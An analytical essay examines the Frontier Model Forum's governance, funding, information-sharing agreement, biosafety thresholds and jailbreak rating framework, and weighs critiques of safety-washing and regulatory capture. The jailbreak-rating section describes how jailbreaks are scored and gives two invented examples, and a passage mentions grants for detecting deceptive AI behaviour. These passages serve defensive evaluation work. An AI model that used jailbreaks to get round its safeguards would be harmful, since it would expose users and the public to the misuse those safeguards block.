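# The Frontier Model Forum: safety coordination or industry lobbying?

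## What the Forum is, who controls it and how it is funded

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a US non-profit organisation through which several of the largest AI developers work together on the safety and security of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its defenders say that no company can manage the most serious dangers of AI alone, so these rivals need somewhere to share what they learn. Its critics see it as an easy way for the companies to look responsible and help shape the rules governments will write for them.

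### Launch and mandate

The four founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, during a debate about how the government should regulate them. The week before, President Biden had met seven AI companies, including all four founders, to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future regulation, as AIwire reported in *Frontier Model Forum*. The companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

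The companies' joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, described "a new industry body" with four objectives. It would advance safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations of models. It would identify best practices for developing and releasing models. It would share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies. It would also support applications of AI to large social problems; the founders' examples were climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

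The Forum later dropped its objective on socially useful applications. It repeated the objective in October 2023, in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, but by September 2024 its *Our mission* page listed only three aims. The September 2026 version of the page lists the same three, slightly reworded, as the Forum's mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry.

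The range of risks the Forum addresses has narrowed too. In 2023 the founders wrote of "a wide range of potential risks" and of trust and safety, the industry's term for dealing with abuse, fraud and harmful content. The Forum's home page now describes its subject as public safety and national security, and its work focuses on large-scale threats such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The narrower scope suits a small organisation and covers the dangers for which the argument from shared risk is strongest. It also leaves out harms that the members' everyday products can cause, such as discrimination or defamation.

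The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists four workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Frontier AI Frameworks. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Specialists from the member firms meet in working groups, sometimes with outside experts, and the Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports on the results. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of about $12 million, and a March 2025 agreement under which members exchange confidential information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

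### Who belongs

For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The measure can be ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 qualifies if it outperforms every model already in wide use in December 2025, even if several newer models beat it. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to bring in more organisations with something to contribute. The founders' definition was much stricter. It required a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, would exclude every existing model.

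A company that wants to join must meet three criteria, which the Forum sets out on its *Membership* page:

- **Capability.** The company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Track record of safety.** It must acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of models throughout their life and that these reviews may delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations.
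- **Contribution.** It must commit itself to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

To meet the safety criterion, a company must show that it has a process that could hold back a release, but it doesn't have to show how well that process works. The Forum mentions no outside check on the evidence and no later review of companies it has admitted.

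Amazon and Meta became the Forum's first new members on 20 May 2024. The Forum required each company to show that it was deploying frontier models or actively building towards them, and that it had a record of building safety measures into development. This test was looser than the one in the 2023 announcement, which had opened membership to organisations that both develop and deploy such models.

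It is unclear whether all six companies are still members. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, the Forum named six members. In November 2026 it released a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting a model to give what its safeguards are meant to withhold. The release, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes supportive quotations from executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta, and the Forum did not say why. Meta may have left, or it may not have taken part in this project. The Forum's website is not a reliable guide to its membership. Its home page has displayed only the four founders next to a report from April 2025, when Amazon and Meta had been members for almost a year. Without an announcement from the Forum or Meta, the June testimony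 is the better evidence, and it points to six members.

The Forum leaves out some companies that the US government treats as important to AI safety. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, and in December they agreed to deadlines under it, including one to hire external auditors by the end of the year, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is voluntary, as is the Forum. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord and belong to the Forum. SpaceX and Nvidia also signed but are not among the Forum's named members, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign.

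### Who controls it

The member firms control the Forum. Siviq, a website that republishes non-profit filings, carries the contents of the Forum's first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024. In the return, the Forum states that it has one class of voting members, each of which may appoint one director. The directors form an operating board, which oversees the executive director. The Forum listed six directors in its December 2025 annual report.

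| Member firm | Director | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
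| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker hold posts in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Crampton leads responsible AI at Microsoft, and Foster's title includes a line of business but no function. Nobody on the board has a title in safety research or security engineering. A critic can reasonably take that as a sign that the companies think the Forum belongs to their policy departments. But policy staff are often the people who can commit a company to an arrangement with its competitors, and the technical work happens below the board. By August 2024 the Forum had set up standing groups for the members' biosafety experts and for their leads on cyber threats and evaluations.

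The Forum reported that in its first year each director spent an average of one hour a week on it, without pay from the Forum. Chris Meserole, whom the founders named as executive director on 25 October 2023, runs it day to day. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. According to the Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he has a background in interpretable machine learning and computational social science. He had also co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, another body founded by technology companies, and organised unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security. The biography lists no earlier job at a member firm, but as executive director he answers to those firms' representatives.

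The Forum's tax return could mislead readers on this point. It lists five voting board members at the end of the Forum's first year and classes four as independent. On this form, "independent" means roughly that a director takes no pay from the organisation and has no significant business dealings with it. The term does not refer to independence from the member firms. The four were the founders' representatives, and the fifth seems to have been Meserole, who was on the payroll.

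The founders originally planned for outsiders to advise the Forum. At launch they said they would establish an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities, with members from a diversity of backgrounds. They repeated the promise in October 2023. That December, in the Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), Meserole listed announcing the board among the plans for 2024. The promise was still on the *Our purpose* page in May 2024, and in September 2024 the Forum described a "global advisory board" that would include leaders from academia and civil society.

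By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence from its website. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its news since the launch, does not mention the appointment of an advisory board, and the annual report names only the six company directors. The Forum appears to have dropped the idea without announcing it or giving a reason. An advisory board could not have overruled the members, but it was the only part of the announced structure that would have given people outside the companies a permanent say in the Forum's priorities.

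### Money and staff

Members' fees fund the Forum. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024, which ended in June 2024, and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Its fiscal 2024 tax return lists $2,000,000 in membership dues and about $1,100 from other sources.

The Forum does not state its membership fee, but a flat fee of $500,000 a year would fit its figures. The average was $500,000 per member both in fiscal 2024, when the Forum had four members for almost all of the year, and in fiscal 2025, when it had six. The Forum was also still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. At that rate, a new member's three-year commitment would come to $1.5 million.

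This is a very small sum for the companies. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. At that rate it takes in $500,000 in about seven minutes, and the Forum's entire revenue for fiscal 2025 in about forty. Membership alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a company cares about safety. The Forum's work may still be valuable, since much of what a coordinating body needs is the time of its members' specialists, which does not appear in its accounts.

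In its first year the Forum spent about $1.03 million, just over half of its income. This included roughly $402,000 on pay and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees, $165,000 on advertising and $74,000 on travel. It made no grants itself because another non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the AI Safety Fund at the time. No independent accountant audited or reviewed its accounts. The Forum had a conflict-of-interest policy but no written whistleblower policy. It said it was drawing up its founding documents that year, so it may have adopted one since.

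The annual report divides spending in each of the two years into programmes, administration and development. Programmes took 55% and administration 42% in one year, compared with 61% and 35% in the other. Judging by the order of the figures, the 61% seems to be for fiscal 2025, as one would expect when start-up costs fall.

The Forum reported one employee on its first return. In March 2024, it made its first hire after Meserole. Its annual report gives no headcount, but $3 million a year could not support a large staff. An organisation of this size can convene experts and publish what they agree on, but it would struggle to inspect the safety work of six of the world's largest technology companies, even if they asked it to.

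### Legal form

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations, which exist to promote a business interest that their members share. It may lobby without a fixed limit on matters related to that interest, while charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), may do only a limited amount of lobbying. The Forum's members cannot deduct the part of their dues that pays for lobbying, so it must either tell them how large that part is or pay a tax itself.

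Organisations choose 501(c)(6) status for different reasons, although critics sometimes treat the Forum's status as a sign of its purpose. The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared open-source software projects, is also a 501(c)(6).

The Forum states on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying", and in August 2024 it described its goal as "to inform and educate, not to lobby". On its first tax return, it confirmed that any lobbying costs were in-house and came to no more than $2,000, though an organisation that spent nothing could give the same answer. Not lobbying is the Forum's own policy rather than a legal requirement, and its board of company representatives could change it.

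## The case for the Forum as safety coordination

The Forum's defenders point out that AI developers face many of the same attackers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try each company's model in turn, and a jailbreak that works on one may work on another. If one company finds the weakness and fixes only its own model, the attacker can move to a rival's. The public is much safer if every developer fixes it, which requires the first company to tell the others.

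That company has little to gain by speaking up alone. It would show competitors a flaw in its product, and perhaps also what its model can do. It might also create legal trouble for itself. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warn that a developer's written record of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

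Suppose six companies each find one flaw that affects all six. A company that shares its flaw loses 2 points through embarrassment and legal risk, and each of the other five gains 1. If all six share, each gains 5 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. If nobody shares, they all stay at 0. But a company that keeps its flaw secret while the others share gains the full 5. Each company therefore does better by keeping its flaw secret, whatever the others do.

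A trusted channel can make companies more willing to share information. Confidentiality rules make sharing less risky, and specialists who deal with each other regularly notice who contributes and can withhold information from those who don't. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly describes sharing as reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust, and warns that its value erodes quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge.

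The Forum's executive director extends the argument to governments. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) said that the hacking abilities of the latest models followed a trend visible for years and should not have surprised anyone. To the extent that they did surprise policymakers, he thought the remedy was to strengthen existing channels, since building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions.

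### The information-sharing agreement

The Forum's most direct answer to this problem is the agreement it announced on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six member firms signed it. The Forum had spent about a year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they would need. It had also tried a simpler approach, helping notify the relevant researchers at the other firms after Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on threats.

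The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who might be responsible and how they operate;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

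Only member firms receive the information. They may use it only for nine purposes listed by the Forum, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that received a collection of jailbreaks from a rival could train its own safeguards to block them, but it could not use the material to improve its model's hacking ability. This restriction matters most for capabilities of concern, because competitors can learn how good a model is from a warning that it can do something dangerous. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

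In February 2026 the Forum reported on the first year of information-sharing in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these exchanges had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the channel to develop material on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends) in biology and cybersecurity, including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them.

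The Forum also planned to pilot sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. That would address a gap, since an attacker can use a non-member's model just as easily. In May 2026 the Forum said it was still working on the expansion.

These reports are reasonable evidence that members use the channel, but they give almost no idea of how much. The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, the number of items exchanged or any case in which one company's warning led another to fix something. It mentions no outside check. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of its safety grading of AI companies, called the details of how the agreement is implemented and used unclear. The February update answered only part of that criticism.

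The missing figures matter because the agreement is voluntary. Five companies could be contributing regularly while the sixth contributes nothing, or all six could be sharing little of value. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, the number of firms that contributed and the typical time to a fix without revealing any jailbreak, so confidentiality does not explain why it hasn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who research jailbreaks and support the agreement, want developers to use it heavily and publish how much they do.

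They also want an independent clearing house that would take reports from any qualified researcher, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities in a similar way since 1988. Outsiders cannot report directly to the Forum's channel, so a flaw found by an independent researcher reaches it only if a member firm passes it on.

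The Forum keeps its channel separate from government oversight because, it argues, companies would share less if sharing triggered incident-reporting duties. It distinguishes voluntary sharing, which includes early warnings and near misses, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it has no role in mandatory reporting. Its argument is sound, and other industries have made similar distinctions. But the separation means that six companies could all know about a serious weakness before any regulator does, so the channel cannot replace a duty to report.

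### Common practices

Defenders also credit the Forum with helping developers agree on how to manage risk. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs on subjects from red teaming to the security of AI agents. Its five longer technical reports explain how to put a frontier AI framework into practice. Four, published in 2025, cover testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, building safeguards and using outside assessors. The fifth, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), applies the approach to one kind of risk. By then every member firm had published a framework that identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

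The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) contains the best example of what the companies agree on and where their agreement stops, which is its threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

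The threshold is based on what a model can do. A company could instead base it on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Or it could set a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe, which addresses the risk directly but is very hard to estimate. The Forum regards capability as a workable compromise.

The Forum recommends that a company combine several kinds of evidence to find out whether a model has reached the threshold, since no single result is conclusive. Question sets test what the model knows. Biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from it. In an uplift study, researchers give the same tasks to people with and without the model and compare how well they do. Crossing the threshold is a signal to assess the risk further or add safeguards. It does not by itself require the company to withhold the model, partly because someone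 with good instructions would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

All six member firms had a version of this threshold in May 2025, but the versions differed:

| Member firm | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources from 2023 |
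| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not specified in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Resources currently available |
| Microsoft | Someone with low skills | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Not specified in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

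The baseline, shown in the last column, could decide the outcome. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, 35% with the tools that anyone can get today and 40% with a new model. The model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 baseline, which most people would call significant, but only 5 over today's tools. Two companies using different baselines could therefore run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it needed stronger safeguards.

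The Forum recognises that if the baseline keeps moving, each new model may look like a small step even as the total danger grows, but that a fixed baseline may become unrealistic with time. In its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published a month later, it still left the choice open. It also let each company decide how much help counts as "significant", and acknowledged that this makes companies harder to compare.

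So the companies agreed on which danger to look for but not on when they had found it. Even this partial agreement is useful, because a government or a new developer can see in one place what the leading companies test for and where their policies diverge. But the Forum was mostly describing a consensus that already existed in its members' frameworks. It similarly presents *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as a snapshot of current practices across the field. A company can endorse all of these documents without changing what it does.

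### Rating jailbreaks

The Forum's newest product, the jailbreak rating framework it released in November 2026, is more specific. Jailbreaks range from those that produce nothing of practical use to those that could give criminals dangerous abilities. The Forum argues that without a common scale, companies rate the same jailbreak differently and may work on minor problems before serious ones. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

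Assessors score a jailbreak in four categories, and the method combines the scores into a tier:

- capability gain: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do;
- capability scope: how wide a range of abilities it unlocks;
- ease of deployment: how readily an attacker can put it to use;
- ease of discovery: how easily an attacker could find it.

Anthropic had published a draft in July 2026 with four very similar categories, and its scales show how such a method can work. Assessors add up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop and the jailbreak stays at level 0. They may raise the final level if it seems too low for the danger, but may not lower it.

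Here are two invented jailbreaks rated on Anthropic's draft scales, which may differ from the Forum's:

| Category | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Finds only a flaw that free scanners already detect: 0 | Greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused: 4 |
| Breadth | Works on one flaw only | Works on many kinds of target and task |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs almost no skill | Needs almost no skill |
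| Ease of discovery | Already public | Already public |
| Result | Level 0, informational | Level 4, critical |

Jailbreak A gives attackers nothing new, so a company with a small security team should deal with B first, even though both are public, easy to use, and might look equally alarming on social media.

The same jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Finding it with a jailbroken model just before then would have been extremely valuable to an attacker, but finding it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

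This dependence on context is one reason assessors may disagree. They have to judge what attackers can already do with other tools, including other AI models, to score capability gain, and guess how long a stranger would need to find the technique to score ease of discovery. The Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. Until the Forum publishes results, the framework is a sensible but unproven way to measure risk. The Forum describes this version as preliminary and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

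A shared scale would still be an improvement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August that developers grade jailbreaks by private criteria that vary between companies, and have reason to play down the severity because successful jailbreaks embarrass them. A public method makes a low rating easier to challenge, but developers will still have that incentive if they keep grading their own models. When it announced the framework, the Forum did not commit its members to publishing their ratings or to fixing the worst jailbreaks by a deadline. The framework also covers only cyber threats, so it would not apply to a jailbreak that produced help with a biological weapon.

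### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers, so its results are easier to check. The Forum's four founding companies created it in late 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum's annual report does not show how much of the fund's $12 million came from the companies rather than the donors.

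In the first round, 12 recipients shared $4 million. They worked on tests for biological risks and ways to address dangerous capabilities and identify deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but the Forum says it has allocated "more than $10m". The larger figure might include administration or grants outside the two rounds, but the Forum does not explain the difference. By either figure, most of the money has gone to research, and less than $3 million of the original $12 million is left. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The annual report mentions no plan to replenish the fund.

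The fund has also become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute ran it until 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. An organisation whose board consists of AI company representatives now manages grants for research into the dangers of AI, including tests of the kind of model those companies sell. The Forum had a practical reason to take over, and nothing in its published account suggests that it has steered money away from subjects awkward for the companies. But researchers who hope for another grant now have a reason to be careful about criticising those companies.

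One of the fund's first grants helped produce a result that was unflattering to the industry. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Experts checked its 322 questions, many of which include original photographs or microscope images. The questions are about troubleshooting methods that are useful in medicine but could also help someone make a dangerous virus. Scientists usually learn this kind of troubleshooting at the bench rather than from textbooks.

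SecureBio and its collaborators released the first results in April 2025. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so the gap has probably grown.

The test is directly relevant to the biosafety threshold because troubleshooting is one kind of help that could bring a novice closer to an expert. It measures the quality of a model's answers, but an uplift study is better suited to measuring whether a novice could follow them successfully in a laboratory. SecureBio has made the test questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so people outside the Forum can test its members' models.

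## The case that the Forum serves its members' interests

The Forum's critics can accept that some of this work is useful and still make two charges, which need different evidence. Those who accuse the Forum of safety-washing think it changes little and mainly improves its members' reputations. Those who accuse it of regulatory capture think it changes a great deal, by steering public rules towards what its members want. Both charges can be true. A Forum that has little effect on its own members could still influence the law, because officials may listen more readily to a company with a good reputation for safety.

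### Safety-washing

Criticism began on the day of the launch. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that fear of machines taking over distracts people from actual problems such as data theft, surveillance and insecure work, as PYMNTS reported in *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*. She wanted regulation to "come externally", from a government representing the people. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, responded to the Forum with "Because self-regulation always goes so well!" The timing also looked convenient for the companies, which were rallying around voluntary measures just before an expected push for binding laws in the United States and the European Union, as CNN (2023) noted.

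Two other critics often cited in this debate were writing about the British government's AI Safety Summit, not the Forum. AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, wrote that AI policy was starting to look like "safety washing", criticising the summit and the attention it gave to frontier models. The Citizens (2023), a British campaign group, complained that the summit put a far-off apocalypse ahead of present harms.

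*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety-washing as creating an appearance of robust safety through disclosures or formal metrics that do little to improve actual safety. By this definition, a company can safety-wash even if its staff are sincere.

Considerable evidence supports the charge. Membership places almost no burden on these companies, the Forum's documents mostly describe what members already do, and nobody outside can see how much the members share. *Beyond Training* (2026), which uses the Forum as a standard example of self-regulation, adds that an industry body can bind its members but has no legal power over companies that stay out or people who modify freely downloadable models. Members also can't easily vouch for one another without an independent certifier. The paper allows that an industry group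 could set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, so the weakness comes from the form these companies chose, not from cooperation itself.

Concern for reputation can also produce real safety work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators policed one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. One operator's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the others had reason to care about the worst performer. AI developers are in a similar position. But the nuclear institute had close ties to the industry's mutual insurer, and the government could revoke an operator's licence, whereas the Forum has no insurer or licensing authority behind it. The constant threat of stricter regulation also helped the nuclear institute.

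A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that some industry groups are cheap publicity while others are powerful and independent, and suggested ways to tell them apart. The Forum does badly on budget, staff and independence. The commenter also asked how many employees at the member firms do Forum work as part of their jobs. The Forum does not publish that number, which might be more informative than its accounts.

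The virology test and a year of exchanges about jailbreaks are hard to reconcile with the strongest charge against the Forum, that it is only for show. The more modest charge, that members get more credit for belonging than the public evidence can justify, is harder to rebut.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises his view that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. In the best-known version, established companies favour strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. The risk of capture is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which is true of frontier AI.

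Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a broader definition that also covers rules that are too weak. It has two conditions:

- a policy outcome goes against the public interest;
- that outcome results from industry influence on policymakers.

A company that persuades a legislature to require a test that prevents accidents has influenced policy without capturing it. Legislators can also write a bad law without help from industry, which is a failure but not capture. To show capture, a critic therefore has to show more than that the Forum's members met officials or that a law resembles their documents.

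Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most feared weak regulation, or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy, though very little AI law existed at the time.

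The study covers AI companies in general, but its account of agenda-setting fits the Forum well. One interviewee called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. The Forum exists partly to produce such a consensus, and it also helps decide which dangers receive expert attention. The Forum's list of publications includes no brief on surveillance, working conditions or the use of other people's data to train models, which are the problems Bender raised.

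One expert in the study said companies do not need to pay academic researchers to change their minds, because they can support those who already agree with them. The AI Safety Fund could do this without any improper decision by the Forum, since a fund for research on catastrophic misuse will naturally support people who think catastrophic misuse is important.

### The evidence from news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map how capture happens. A group of experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research, they listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers.

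They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection compiled by experts, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025. Two researchers read each article independently, marked the mechanisms they saw and then settled their differences by discussion.

The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 Reuters stories. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate and evading or contesting existing laws. Articles from around the French summit contained about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods. Nearly half of the articles included a justification for industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

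These figures do not measure how far industry has captured AI policy. The researchers picked articles about AI regulation, and the experts' collection deliberately focused on capture, so a high count was likely. The two readers also differed in their judgements. Before discussion, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. The study can also count instances that do not meet Wei and colleagues' conditions. For example, it counts a company that breaks a privacy law even if no policy changes as a result. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

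The study does not name the Forum, but two of the mechanisms of capture it lists resemble the charges against the Forum. One is standard-setting by a consortium without other relevant stakeholders. The Forum partly fits, because only company representatives sit on its board, though outside experts join some of its work. The other is "ethics washing", in which companies pose as guardians of safety or transparency without taking meaningful action. By listing this as a mechanism of capture, the researchers treat a good reputation as a way to gain influence.

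Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture to argue against a central AI regulator. It warns that groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers and media companies, could also capture the regulator. Wei and colleagues are also wary of companies that accuse others of capture when it suits them. The charge can come from opponents of all AI regulation as well as from people who want much more of it.

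### The profit motive

Some safety advocates argue that AI companies will shape their own oversight whatever their leaders believe. Training a frontier model requires enormous amounts of computing power, paid for by investors and large technology companies that expect a return. If a developer regularly gave up profitable releases for safety, its backers could move their money to a less cautious rival. On this view, the companies that stay at the frontier are those that put profit first. They will keep voluntary promises while doing so requires little sacrifice, and will resist outside rules or try to make them easy to satisfy.

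Supporters of this argument point to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days. Most of the staff had threatened to leave, so the pressure did not come only from investors, but the board's formal authority gave it little leverage over people who could take the talent and computing power elsewhere.

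If the argument is right, the Forum should do well at technical work that also improves its members' products, such as making models harder to jailbreak, and badly at anything that would cost them a lot of money. Its record so far fits this prediction, but also fits the more innocent explanation that a small voluntary body starts with what its members can agree on.

The argument doesn't establish which policies would serve a company's profits in a particular case. A disaster could bring lawsuits, lost customers and much harsher regulation, so even a company that cares only about profit has reason to want some safety rules, especially ones that bind its competitors. The argument can also become impossible to test, because a critic can say that a company opposes a law to avoid the cost or supports it to burden rivals. Readers can judge which explanation is better only by examining the content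 of the rule.

### From company policy to law

Frontier AI frameworks are a good test because companies wrote them before governments required them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early framework |
| May 2024 | Companies promise at the AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| November 2024 | The Forum publishes a brief on the components of a framework |
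| April to August 2025 | The Forum publishes four technical reports on putting frameworks into practice |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes a code of practice that includes a duty to write a framework |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks |
| March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act, a similar law |

Company policy has plainly influenced these laws. As early as 2024, one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were setting the agenda for regulation.

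The Forum's part is much less clear. It did not originate the idea, since the Seoul commitments came almost six months before its brief on a framework's components. It may have given lawmakers a common vocabulary, but the sequence of events does not show that they borrowed from it. They also departed from the Forum on an important point, the definition of a frontier model. The Forum defines one by its performance compared with other models. California and New York use the amount of computation in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model*.

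A provision in SB 53 gives the Forum its most direct opportunity to shape regulation. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name the Forum, but the Forum's reports are an obvious place to look for such a consensus. Its members could therefore influence what counts as compliance without any change to the law.

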